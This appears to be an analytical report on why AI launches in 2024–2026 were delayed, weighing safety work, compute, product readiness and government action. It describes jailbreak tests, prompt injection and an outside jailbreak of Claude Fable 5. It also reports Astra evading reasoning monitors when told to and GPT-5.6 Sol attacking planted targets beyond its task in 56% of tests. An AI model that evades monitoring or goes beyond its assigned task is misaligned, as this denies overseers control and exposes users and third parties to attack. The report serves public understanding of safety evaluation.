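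Astra's own test results then added to the delay. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. The next day, it told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also promised tests by outside safety organisations and government agencies.

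Eleven days later, a significant share of that work was still on hold, along with the company's largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It was moving safety research to the new, more secure systems before other work. The training run restarted on 28 August.

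On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage somewhat. According to the system card, OpenAI generated the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests with attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models were therefore bound to score badly. To check that Astra had not simply learned to resist one attacker, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

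A refusal rate of 91.5% is also not enough protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through would be:

1 − 0.915ⁿ

After eight attempts, an attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. With GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% refusal rate, the chance would be 65% after only two. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and repeated attempts can expose an account. The system card partly accounts for this with a test in which an automated attacker adapts its approach over a conversation, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, but OpenAI still relies on further safeguards. Classifiers can stop what the model fails to refuse, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a model that refuses more.

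OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not start an attack on its own. The company built a test like the one that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

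Astra did worse than Sol on other tests. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not prove reliable behaviour. The company knew about the weaker monitoring before launch but released Astra because it judged the overall risk low enough. Other people could have weighed the same results differently. A model can pass a safety gate without being safer than its predecessor in every respect.

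OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September for selected organisations in Daybreak. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that starting with businesses would let them deal with vulnerabilities. Axios reported that software developers and ChatGPT subscribers would have to wait. ChatGPT Plus subscribers began to get the model the next day, when Altman apologised for the "messy" rollout.

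OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a much smaller group of testers. A spokesperson told Forlini that these were people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It said it would extend the abilities to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model helped them without adding too much risk of misuse. Defenders have reason to want this soon. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the July break-in, the models refused, and the company turned to an open Chinese model instead.

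### How much of the wait safety explains

Subscribers waited for Astra in several ways, and the safety account explains some of them much better than others.

Safety work explains most of Astra's delay before 3 September. A spokesperson said Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks", first because of the pause after the Hugging Face break-in and then because OpenAI took extra time over safety. The company didn't give the original launch date, so the length of the delay is unknown. Twenty-seven days passed between the first warning about a Critical rating and the launch, but some of that time would have passed anyway. The threshold that slowed Astra was in a policy OpenAI first published in 2023. The company also held back its own research, which would be an expensive way to deal with a shortage of chips for customers.

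Unfinished safety work doesn't explain why subscribers had to wait after 3 September, because OpenAI had already declared the safeguards good enough for release. Giving defenders a head start might explain the wait, but one day is very little time to find and fix software flaws. A chip shortage isn't a complete explanation either, because OpenAI should then have favoured software developers, who pay for every token, and they had to wait too. OpenAI may have wanted to catch faults with a small group of users before millions arrived, or it may have been bringing servers online in steps. Altman called the launch messy, which fits an organisational problem at least as well as a deliberate safety schedule.

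Safety hardly explains the message limits that followed, though it may have contributed indirectly, because Astra's monitoring uses computing capacity of its own.

The clearest and longest-lasting safety restriction was on advanced cyber abilities. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for finding and fixing software flaws. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, OpenAI first released it to a small number of approved customers because it feared the model could strengthen attackers. Organisations had to apply through Daybreak (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). By then, ordinary subscribers had been using Astra's general abilities for two months, but its most dangerous abilities still required approval.

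### Computer use

Some AI models can operate a computer much as a person does. They process an image of the screen, select where to click or what to type, and then process a new image. Developers call this *computer use* and released it to the public in small steps starting in 2024.

The main new danger with computer use is *prompt injection*. An attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The user may then lose data or money without having done anything wrong. Vetting users does little to prevent this, because the attacker is someone else. A safety trial of computer use therefore limits how many people are exposed and what the model may do for them, and the developer has less need to check who they are than in a trial of hacking abilities.

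Anthropic released computer use through its API as a public beta in October 2024. Any developer could try it, but the company warned that it was experimental and often made mistakes, and recommended starting with low-risk tasks. Working from screenshots alone, the model completed only about 15% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, so a beta label could reflect an unfinished product as much as a safety concern. Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce the ability while models were still fairly weak, so that safety problems would emerge before they could do much harm. OpenAI had reasoned the opposite way with GPT-2, holding back the larger versions until it had studied the smaller ones.

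OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used its own web browser, followed in January 2025. At first, only US subscribers to the $200 Pro plan could use it. Operator asked for approval before important steps such as placing an order, handed control back to the user for passwords and declined some sensitive tasks, including bank transfers. Those precautions address safety, but the price does not, because paying $200 instead of $20 gives a subscriber no extra protection from malicious websites. Starting with a small group on an expensive plan is equally consistent with a safety trial and a shortage of chips. In July 2025, OpenAI folded Operator into a broader ChatGPT agent that was also available to subscribers on cheaper plans.

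Anthropic's pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act inside the user's own browser, looks more like a staged safety trial. In August 2025 the company admitted 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and put others on a waitlist. It published its reason along with the results of tests on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The new protections cut the success rate of prompt injections from 23.6% to 11.2%. On a smaller set of four attack types specific to browsers, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

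An 11.2% success rate is still high for an agent with access to someone's email. If each attack independently had that chance of success, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeded. This gave Anthropic a good reason to keep the group small, and it said it wanted to learn about attacks in real use before expanding. It also blocked some types of website, such as financial services, and required the user's approval for risky actions. Participants still had to be Max subscribers, so cost may have influenced who got in. But Anthropic published the attack success rate alongside the waitlist for 1,000 places, which fits a safety trial better than a compute shortage. It opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to its other paid plans in December.

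By late 2026, computer use had become an ordinary part of paid AI products. Axios reported that Astra can work directly inside other software, and that a launch video showed it formatting a contract and booking a tennis court. Dots are also now open to Plus subscribers.

The defences had also improved. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in its automated tests of instructions planted in outside material, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. OpenAI used different attacks than Anthropic did, so we can't tell from these figures how much safer Astra is than the Claude of 2025. Even a failure rate of one in 476 would matter if attackers could place their instructions where millions of agents read them.

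OpenAI now applies some of its caution while people use the product instead of through a waitlist. When Astra's monitor detects signs that the model may be doing something its user didn't authorise, it can pause the task and prompt the user to review the next step. For software that uses Astra through the API, the task stops without that prompt. OpenAI warned before launch that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent had been running for a long time.

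## Unfinished products, regulation and government orders

A developer with enough chips and finished safeguards may still not launch a feature, because it does not work well enough or because a law or a government blocks it. Anyone who considers only compute and safety will attribute these delays to the wrong cause.

### When the product isn't ready

To be ready for release, a product has to be fast enough, especially in conversation. People will wait a minute for an agent to write a report, but a pause of a few seconds after every sentence makes a voice assistant tiresome. The answers have to be good enough that people come back. The interface has to show what an agent has done and, ideally, let the user undo it. The company also needs support staff who know the product, because someone has to handle the refund if the agent still books the wrong flight.

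Reliability is often the hardest part, because people use an assistant many times a day. If an assistant handles each request correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets five requests in a row right is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With a 99% success rate, the chance is 95%. A feature can therefore look excellent in a short demonstration and still frustrate people who use it every day.

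More chips can speed up slow answers, but they do little for the other faults. Choosing the first users more carefully doesn't help either, since the feature fails for everyone. An unfinished product therefore tends to keep all users waiting, including those who would pay the most and those the developer trusts. The company misses the date it announced, ships only some of the features it promised, or replaces the design.

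A missed release date is weak evidence by itself that a product was unfinished, because safety work runs late too. A serious safety problem can also lead a company to withhold a product from all users, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. A redesign is stronger evidence, especially if the company can say what the old design did badly.

### Apple's delayed Siri

Apple's upgrade of its voice assistant, Siri, left all of these traces. In June 2024, at its yearly developers' conference, Apple showed a more personal Siri that could act inside apps. Chang and Chen report in DIGITIMES Asia that Apple expected to release this version by late 2024 or early 2025. Smaller improvements did arrive with that year's iPhone software. Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* notes that users could type to Siri and that it became better at following a conversation.

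In March 2025, Apple delayed the main features, saying they would take "longer than we thought" and that it now expected them "in the coming year", according to TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri*. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported that Apple also took down the video of an advertisement that showed them.

Willison (2025) quoted a Bloomberg report that the head of Apple's Siri team had told staff the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. At two-thirds, an assistant would get five requests in a row right only 13% of the time. He also said competitors might have launched features in this state. Product readiness therefore depends partly on a company's own standard, so two companies with equally good assistants could launch a year apart.

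Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave a fuller explanation in June 2025. Apple had been working on two versions of Siri's underlying design, V1 and V2. The 2024 videos showed V1. Apple had V1 working by then and had "high confidence" in delivering it, with December as the target, according to an interview quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Insists It Had a Working Version of Personalized Siri Features*. After months of work, Apple concluded that V1 would never be good enough and moved to V2, according to Federighi's account in TechRadar's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*.

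This account suits Apple, because it makes the company look demanding and counters the suspicion that the 2024 demonstration was never real. But leaked figures from March, which Apple had not meant the public to hear, support it. The pattern of access fits too. If chips had been short, Apple could still have served some users, but nobody got the main features at any price. Safety may have played some part, because an assistant that reads private messages and acts inside apps is exposed to prompt injection, but a failure rate of at least one in five is enough to explain the delay.

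Apple presented the rebuilt assistant as Siri AI on 8 June 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026) identifies it as the version first previewed in 2024. According to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), Apple had used Google's Gemini models to train it, and in early testing it could answer complex questions and carry out multi-step requests. Apple released it to the public on 14 September, 27 months after the first demonstration.

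Even then, Apple labelled it a beta and offered it only in English at first, as Gizmodo's *Here's When You Can Finally Download iOS 27 and Siri AI* reported. Apple added more languages on 26 October.

Siri AI also had a waitlist. MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026) reported that Apple could adjust the waiting times it displayed according to demand and capacity, and that some testers had waited up to a week during the summer. So the main cause of delay probably changed from product work to capacity at the very end. Counting from Apple's first planned release, product work delayed Siri AI by roughly a year and a half, and capacity by perhaps a few days. Someone who first looked at Siri AI in September would have seen only the waitlist and might have blamed the whole delay on a chip shortage.

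### When a feature stops at a border

A feature delayed by regulation works in one country but not in another, even though users in both pay the same price and could use the same servers. A chip shortage or an unreliable product would normally affect users in both countries.

Availability can also differ between countries for reasons other than law, because companies often launch at home first or in one language. The best evidence of a legal cause comes from comparing users who differ in little except the law that applies to them.

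Siri AI comes close to this. Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that people in the EU would get the assistant on Macs and Vision Pro headsets, but not on iPhones or iPads. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. The law applies to platforms that the European Commission has designated, including the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems.

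Apple argued that the Commission's reading of the law would force it to let any company's assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without enough protection. Apple proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could use the same features safely. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce this system over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

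Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said that nothing in the DMA prohibits a company from introducing new products. He described Apple's plan as a request for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have an equal chance.

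Both accounts can be accurate. Apple doesn't need EU approval before it ships Siri AI, but the law attaches a condition to the launch, and Apple won't meet that condition as the Commission interprets it. Apple's security worry is plausible, since rival assistants would be exposed to prompt injection too, but keeping rivals out for 18 months would also have helped Siri.

mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) offers a more sceptical explanation. Its author suspects that Siri AI wasn't finished and that Apple used the law as a pretext. He points out that many languages were missing even from the beta, and that Apple could have launched in Europe without some extras, as Google does with Gemini. Missing languages could explain a delay for German speakers. They can't explain why the English version works on a Mac in the EU and not on an iPhone there. The second point is stronger, because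 it suggests that Apple had a choice between a reduced product and none. When mobiFlip published this on 2 November, European iPhones still didn't have Siri AI, although the outlook was apparently "optimistic".

Apple delayed its AI features in Europe for a second time, according to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026). *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) reported that users in China also had to wait.

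The list of countries where a product is delayed can help identify the law behind the delay. Apple's announcement covered the 27 EU member states. OpenAI's nine-week delay for Dots, which Ortiz put down to regulatory approvals, also covered the UK and Switzerland. The DMA doesn't apply in either country, so it can't explain all of that delay. Data-protection law would fit better, because the rules are similar across all these countries.

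### The executive order of June 2026

The US federal government affected three large AI launches between June and September 2026. Its new rules for doing so were still incomplete when the first two disputes began.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to attend (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The order makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

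Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit.

The length of the review had been controversial. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, but some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

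How long a 30-day review delays a launch depends on how much work is left when the developer hands over the model. If the developer still has five weeks of its own safety work to do, the review can finish first without delaying the launch. If the model is otherwise ready, the review could add the full 30 days. The 30 days also cover only the time until the first trusted partners get access, so the public may wait longer.

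According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), agencies had until 1 August to design this voluntary framework. For the rest of June, developers knew that the government wanted to review their models but didn't know how the reviews would work.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a government letter citing national security. The letter banned all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern.

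The government did this through export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. US law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country. The government's action was the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier AI model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

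The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users, including Americans.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

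Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In its view, the Amazon technique got past the classifiers only for requests within this margin and did not reach the model's dangerous abilities. The company argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases by leading developers if the same standard applied to everyone. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

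This is the judgement of a company with a product to defend, and the government may have had information it didn't share. Anthropic's comparison also covers only what the researchers obtained, and a refined version of their technique might have obtained more. Still, if eight other models could write the same code, the finding didn't show that Fable 5 had added a new danger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the ban. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

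Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day, though Anthropic chose tighter terms for subscribers. As part of the resolution, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

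Access seems to have depended on the government's use of export controls as well as on the danger. Mythos 5 came back four days before the ban on Fable 5 ended, even though it has fewer safeguards. The ban was based on nationality, although a jailbreak works equally well for an American and a foreigner. Both facts make more sense under export controls, which depend on who receives the technology. It's also much easier to check a short list of US organisations than hundreds of millions of users.

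### GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff that the government had asked the company to release the model first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. The White House had already opposed wider access to Claude Mythos Preview, but Stan describes the OpenAI request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

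The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request. Its wording was milder than Altman's. It described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials only received a list. It called the limit a short-term step and objected that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them.

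OpenAI also gave a safety reason of its own for a phased release, writing that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, had not reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chrome and Firefox browsers' code, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI planned to use the preview to check whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work.

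Capacity also limited one part of the launch. OpenAI announced a very fast version of Sol, running on chips made by Cerebras, for July. Only some customers would get it at first, while OpenAI added capacity.

According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI said it was offering a preview because the government had announced a review but not yet worked out the details. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, doubted that the review was voluntary, writing "So much for voluntary review", and Hess (2026), in *OpenAI to release GPT 5.6 model on staggered basis*, described the same worry in the industry. OpenAI could legally have refused the review, but the request came 12 days after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree.

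*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set the general release for Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and more than three weeks before the framework's deadline.

The framework existed by the time OpenAI finished GPT-6 Astra, and the government reviewed the model before its release on 3 September. Altman called the review a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check what the government asks of developers under it.

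The review may not have delayed Astra. OpenAI was still doing its own safety work in the weeks before launch, and the review could have happened largely at the same time. Outsiders can't tell whether it added any delay without knowing when officials first got access.

### Whose safety decision?

Whether a government-ordered delay counts as a safety delay depends on whose decision we want to explain. The government restricted both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 because of cybersecurity concerns, so both were safety delays on the government's part, even if its concern about Fable 5 was mistaken.

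The developer's reason may be quite different, and that reason is what matters when judging its restraint. A useful test is what the company would have done without the government. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and wanted to keep it available, so the suspension is not evidence that Anthropic was being cautious. Evidence of its caution has to come from the safeguards it built before launch. The new classifier made Fable 5 harder to misuse, but Anthropic built it in response to a ban it considered unjustified.

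GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased release, so it might have started with a small group anyway. But it objected that the government's process kept the models from users, which suggests that it would otherwise have moved faster or admitted more people. The government's request probably explains most of the 13 days. For Astra, OpenAI's own decision to slow down is much better evidence of restraint than its agreement to the review.

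In the dispute over Siri AI, Apple is the side citing safety, while the European Commission wants to protect competition. A government can therefore cause a delay without having any safety reason for it.

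## Voice and video: launches with several causes at once

In the first half of 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a ChatGPT voice mode that could hold a spoken conversation and a video generator called Sora. Paying subscribers waited about four months for the voice mode and almost ten for Sora. OpenAI gave computing capacity, safety and product quality as reasons for both delays. It has since replaced that voice mode and shut down Sora, but both launches left enough evidence to separate some of the causes and see how they affected one another.

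### How the causes interact

Safeguards run on the same kind of chips as the product. OpenAI monitors all customer work in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, such as a web browser. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for this but gives no figure. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring in its own research took roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varied a lot between tasks. If that figure also applied to customer work, the invented agent that needed 34,700 chips would need about 41,600. A developer that couldn't get more chips would have to serve a sixth fewer users. A safety decision can therefore delay a launch by worsening the chip shortage, and an outsider would see only the shortage.

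The delay from safety checks also depends on the product. Sora took at least a few seconds to make a video, and OpenAI ran some of its checks during that time so users didn't have to wait longer, according to the company's *Sora System Card* (2024). Sora's child-safety classifiers checked two frames per second of video, or 40 frames for a 20-second clip. A voice assistant has no such pause, so a safeguard has to check the speech while the model is talking and cut it off mid-sentence if something goes wrong.

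Starting with a small group of users lets the developer see whether its servers can handle the load, how people try to misuse the feature and what annoys them. The size of the group doesn't show which of these matters most, but the length of the trial is a weak clue, because server overload shows up within days.

Sora had a small group of this kind for nine months. More than 300 early users, many of them artists and filmmakers, made over 500,000 requests. OpenAI used some of this material to test its safeguards. It also learned that visible watermarks interfered with the artists' work, and later let paying users download videos without them. The trial was far too small to test the servers, because 500,000 requests in nine months is only about 1,800 a day. About 1,100 Plus subscribers could have made as many at the allowance OpenAI later set for them.

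A delay for one reason also gives other teams more time. Suppose safety testing could end on 1 October, but the chips for the launch don't arrive until 1 December. The testers will probably use the two extra months to try more attacks or test a newer version of the model, so testing ends in late November. An outsider who learns that testing continued until the week of the launch might conclude that testing set the date, even though the chips did.

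A usage cap reduces both server load and possible misuse. Sora's testers learned over many attempts which words triggered a refusal, then rephrased their requests. Someone limited to 50 videos a month needs far longer to learn this and can't flood social media from one account.

How a developer counts usage can suggest why it set a limit. Plus subscribers could make up to 50 Sora videos a month at 480p resolution, or fewer at 720p. A 720p frame has a little over twice as many pixels, so it takes more computing. A sharper fake may be somewhat more convincing, but a company worried mainly about fakes would have little reason to allow fewer videos at the higher resolution. The cap was probably there to save computing, with less misuse as a side benefit.

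### The voice demonstration of May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. ChatGPT could already talk, using one model to turn the user's speech into text, a second to write an answer and a third to read it aloud. With GPT-4 writing the answer, this took 5.4 seconds on average, and the text left out tone of voice and background noise. GPT-4o processed the sound directly and answered in 0.32 seconds on average, about as fast as a person. In the demonstrations it sang, told stories dramatically and calmed a nervous speaker.

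GPT‑4o's text and image abilities began to reach ChatGPT users, including those on the free plan, the day the model was announced, but speech did not. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) said the company would spend the coming "weeks and months" on the infrastructure, usability and safety needed to release the rest. It promised Plus subscribers an early test version, or alpha, of the new voice "in the coming weeks".

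OpenAI released GPT-4o's text features right away and had enough chips to offer them to free users, so a lack of hardware that could run the model is unlikely to explain the wait for voice. The obstacle had to be something particular to speech.

The need for fast replies may be one reason voice launched gradually. The average response time is 0.32 seconds, so one extra second from a busy server makes the pause about four times as long. OpenAI couldn't make voice users queue at busy times, so it needed more spare capacity than for the same amount of text.

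Many users didn't realise they were still waiting for the new voice mode. The ChatGPT app showed "4o" and had a headphone button, so people pressed the button, heard the old voice mode and took it for the new one. Willison (2024) described the confusion two days after the launch in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*. OpenAI soon added a notice to the app saying that the new voice was still to come.

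### Three reasons for a month's delay

On 25 June, OpenAI announced that the alpha, planned for late June, needed another month. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* reproduces the statement in full. OpenAI said it was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", working on the user experience and preparing its infrastructure "to scale to millions while maintaining real-time responses". It planned to start with a small group of users, expand as it learned from them and give all Plus subscribers access in the autumn if the feature met its standards for safety and reliability. Video and screen sharing would follow separately.

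The work on scaling can explain why most subscribers had to wait until autumn, but it hardly explains why the first few had to wait until July, since a small alpha doesn't need servers for millions of people. The work on refusals and usability could explain that earlier wait, because both matter even with a hundred users.

An accident that same week supports this reading. OpenAI gave a few people the new voice by mistake, and one of them recorded it telling a spooky story with thunder in the background. Willison (2024) noted in *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* that OpenAI confirmed the error. The company's servers could evidently run the feature for a handful of users, so OpenAI probably still needed to improve its behaviour before releasing it to a small group.

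The testing schedule also makes an extra month for safety fixes plausible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red-teamers tested the model in four phases between early March and late June. There were 10 testers in the first phase, 30 in the second and 65 in each of the last two. They used the voice mode in the iPhone app, as customers would, only in the final phase. That phase ended at about the time the alpha was supposed to begin, which left almost no time to fix what the last group found. However, the same testers could also have found faults unrelated to safety.

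OpenAI had also withdrawn one of the voices, "Sky", in May after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her. This is unlikely to have caused the delay, because OpenAI could launch with its other voices.

### What the headlines left out

News coverage can easily reduce several reasons for a delay to one. The headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant to address safety issues* gives only safety as a reason, though the article quotes all three and its first sentence says OpenAI wanted to process requests from millions of users "safely and effectively". VentureBeat likewise called content refusal "the reason" before printing the full statement. When the alpha opened at the end of July, The Decoder wrote simply that OpenAI had delayed it "for security reasons".

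OpenAI's wording made this easy, because it mentioned content refusal first, after the words "For example", and someone who needs a single reason will tend to take the first one. But OpenAI never said the reasons were in order of importance.

The opposite mistake followed in the autumn. On 31 October 2024, in a Reddit Q&A with other OpenAI executives, Altman wrote that the company faced "hard decisions" about how to divide its compute. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*, under a headline about computing capacity slowing product rollouts, reported that the shortage would delay Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI's name for the new voice. Subscribers had already been using it for weeks. Its ability to see through the phone's camera still had no release date, according to a user's summary of the session in *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024).

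A June headline attributed the delay in voice to safety, and a November headline attributed it to chips. Both had some basis, but each gave only one of several causes, and PYMNTS also applied its cause to the wrong step of the launch.

### From the alpha to the camera

The alpha began on 30 July with what Axios (2024) called a small number of Plus subscribers. Quartz reported that OpenAI would invite more over the following weeks. Invitations came by email, and VentureBeat found it unclear how OpenAI had chosen the first users. Random selection would suit a test of servers and ordinary use, while selection based on people's past behaviour would suggest concern about misuse.

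On 8 August, OpenAI published the system card, which gives much better evidence of what the safety work involved. Some of the risks hardly exist in text. In rare cases during testing, the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. A person could also try to make it imitate someone else's voice to commit fraud, identify a stranger from a recording, or guess a speaker's intelligence from their voice.

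OpenAI limited the model to preset voices, four at first, and built a classifier that checks whether the model's voice matches the chosen preset while it is speaking. If it doesn't match, the system ends the conversation. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. That share would be lower in everyday use, where real deviations are rare.

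OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier might end more conversations than necessary, particularly in languages other than English, and described this as a quality and usability problem. Reducing these false alarms would be both safety work and product work, so OpenAI may have partly meant the same task by "safety" and "user experience".

Training also changed the model's behaviour. An early version correctly refused to identify speakers by their voice 83% of the time, and the released version did so 98% of the time. On questions about sensitive traits, such as a speaker's accent, accuracy rose from 60% to 84%. Little work remained on content that OpenAI already prohibited in text, because the model gave safe answers 93% of the time in audio, compared with 95% in text. These figures show that OpenAI had real problems to solve before launch, but OpenAI doesn't date the early version, so we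 can't tell how much of the improvement came in the extra month.

To avoid reproducing copyrighted songs, OpenAI built filters to block music and told the model not to sing at all in the alpha, even though singing had been part of the May demonstration. At the end of October, OpenAI was still working on loosening this rule. Copyright therefore limited what the voice could do but did not delay its release.

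OpenAI opened the voice mode to all Plus subscribers in September 2024, as promised. Expanding access over two months gave it time to test the servers and improve the safeguards, so the gradual rollout fits both reasons it gave in June. There is no public evidence of whether the server work or the safeguards were finished last. Plus subscribers also had a daily limit on voice. Longer conversations take more computing and give a determined user more chances to get past the safeguards, but capacity explains a time limit better because the limit applies equally to harmless and harmful conversations.

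Most subscribers in the European Union had to wait until October. OpenAI said some territories required additional external reviews. As with Dots, regulation probably explains the extra wait.

Video and screen sharing arrived in December, seven months after the demonstration. OpenAI had said since June that these would come separately, but it never gave a specific reason for the extra wait. A live camera sends the model a constant stream of images, which takes a lot of computing to process. The camera also shows the faces and homes of people who haven't agreed to take part. Limited capacity, privacy concerns and unfinished engineering are all plausible causes of the delay.

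### Sora's ten-month wait

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024. As BGR pointed out, this was a demonstration and not a public launch. OpenAI gave access to outside safety testers and to selected artists, designers and filmmakers.

In March, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told The Wall Street Journal that Sora would be available "definitely this year". According to Shivam, she said it was still a "research output" and "much more expensive" to run than ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E. OpenAI wanted to lower the cost to about DALL-E's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI will release Sora to the public this year* reported that a simple 20-second video took a few minutes to make and that the model still had trouble with finger movement.

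Murati also said that the risk of misinformation in an election year would affect the launch. Hetzner (2024) put the election in the headline, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*, but began the article with the cost.

In the Reddit session of 31 October, a user asked whether compute or safety was causing the delay. According to NBC Los Angeles, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, replied that the company had to "perfect the model", get safety and impersonation right, and "scale compute!" His answer is consistent with what Murati had said in March, so it is less likely to be an excuse invented for the occasion. He didn't say which of the three would take longest.

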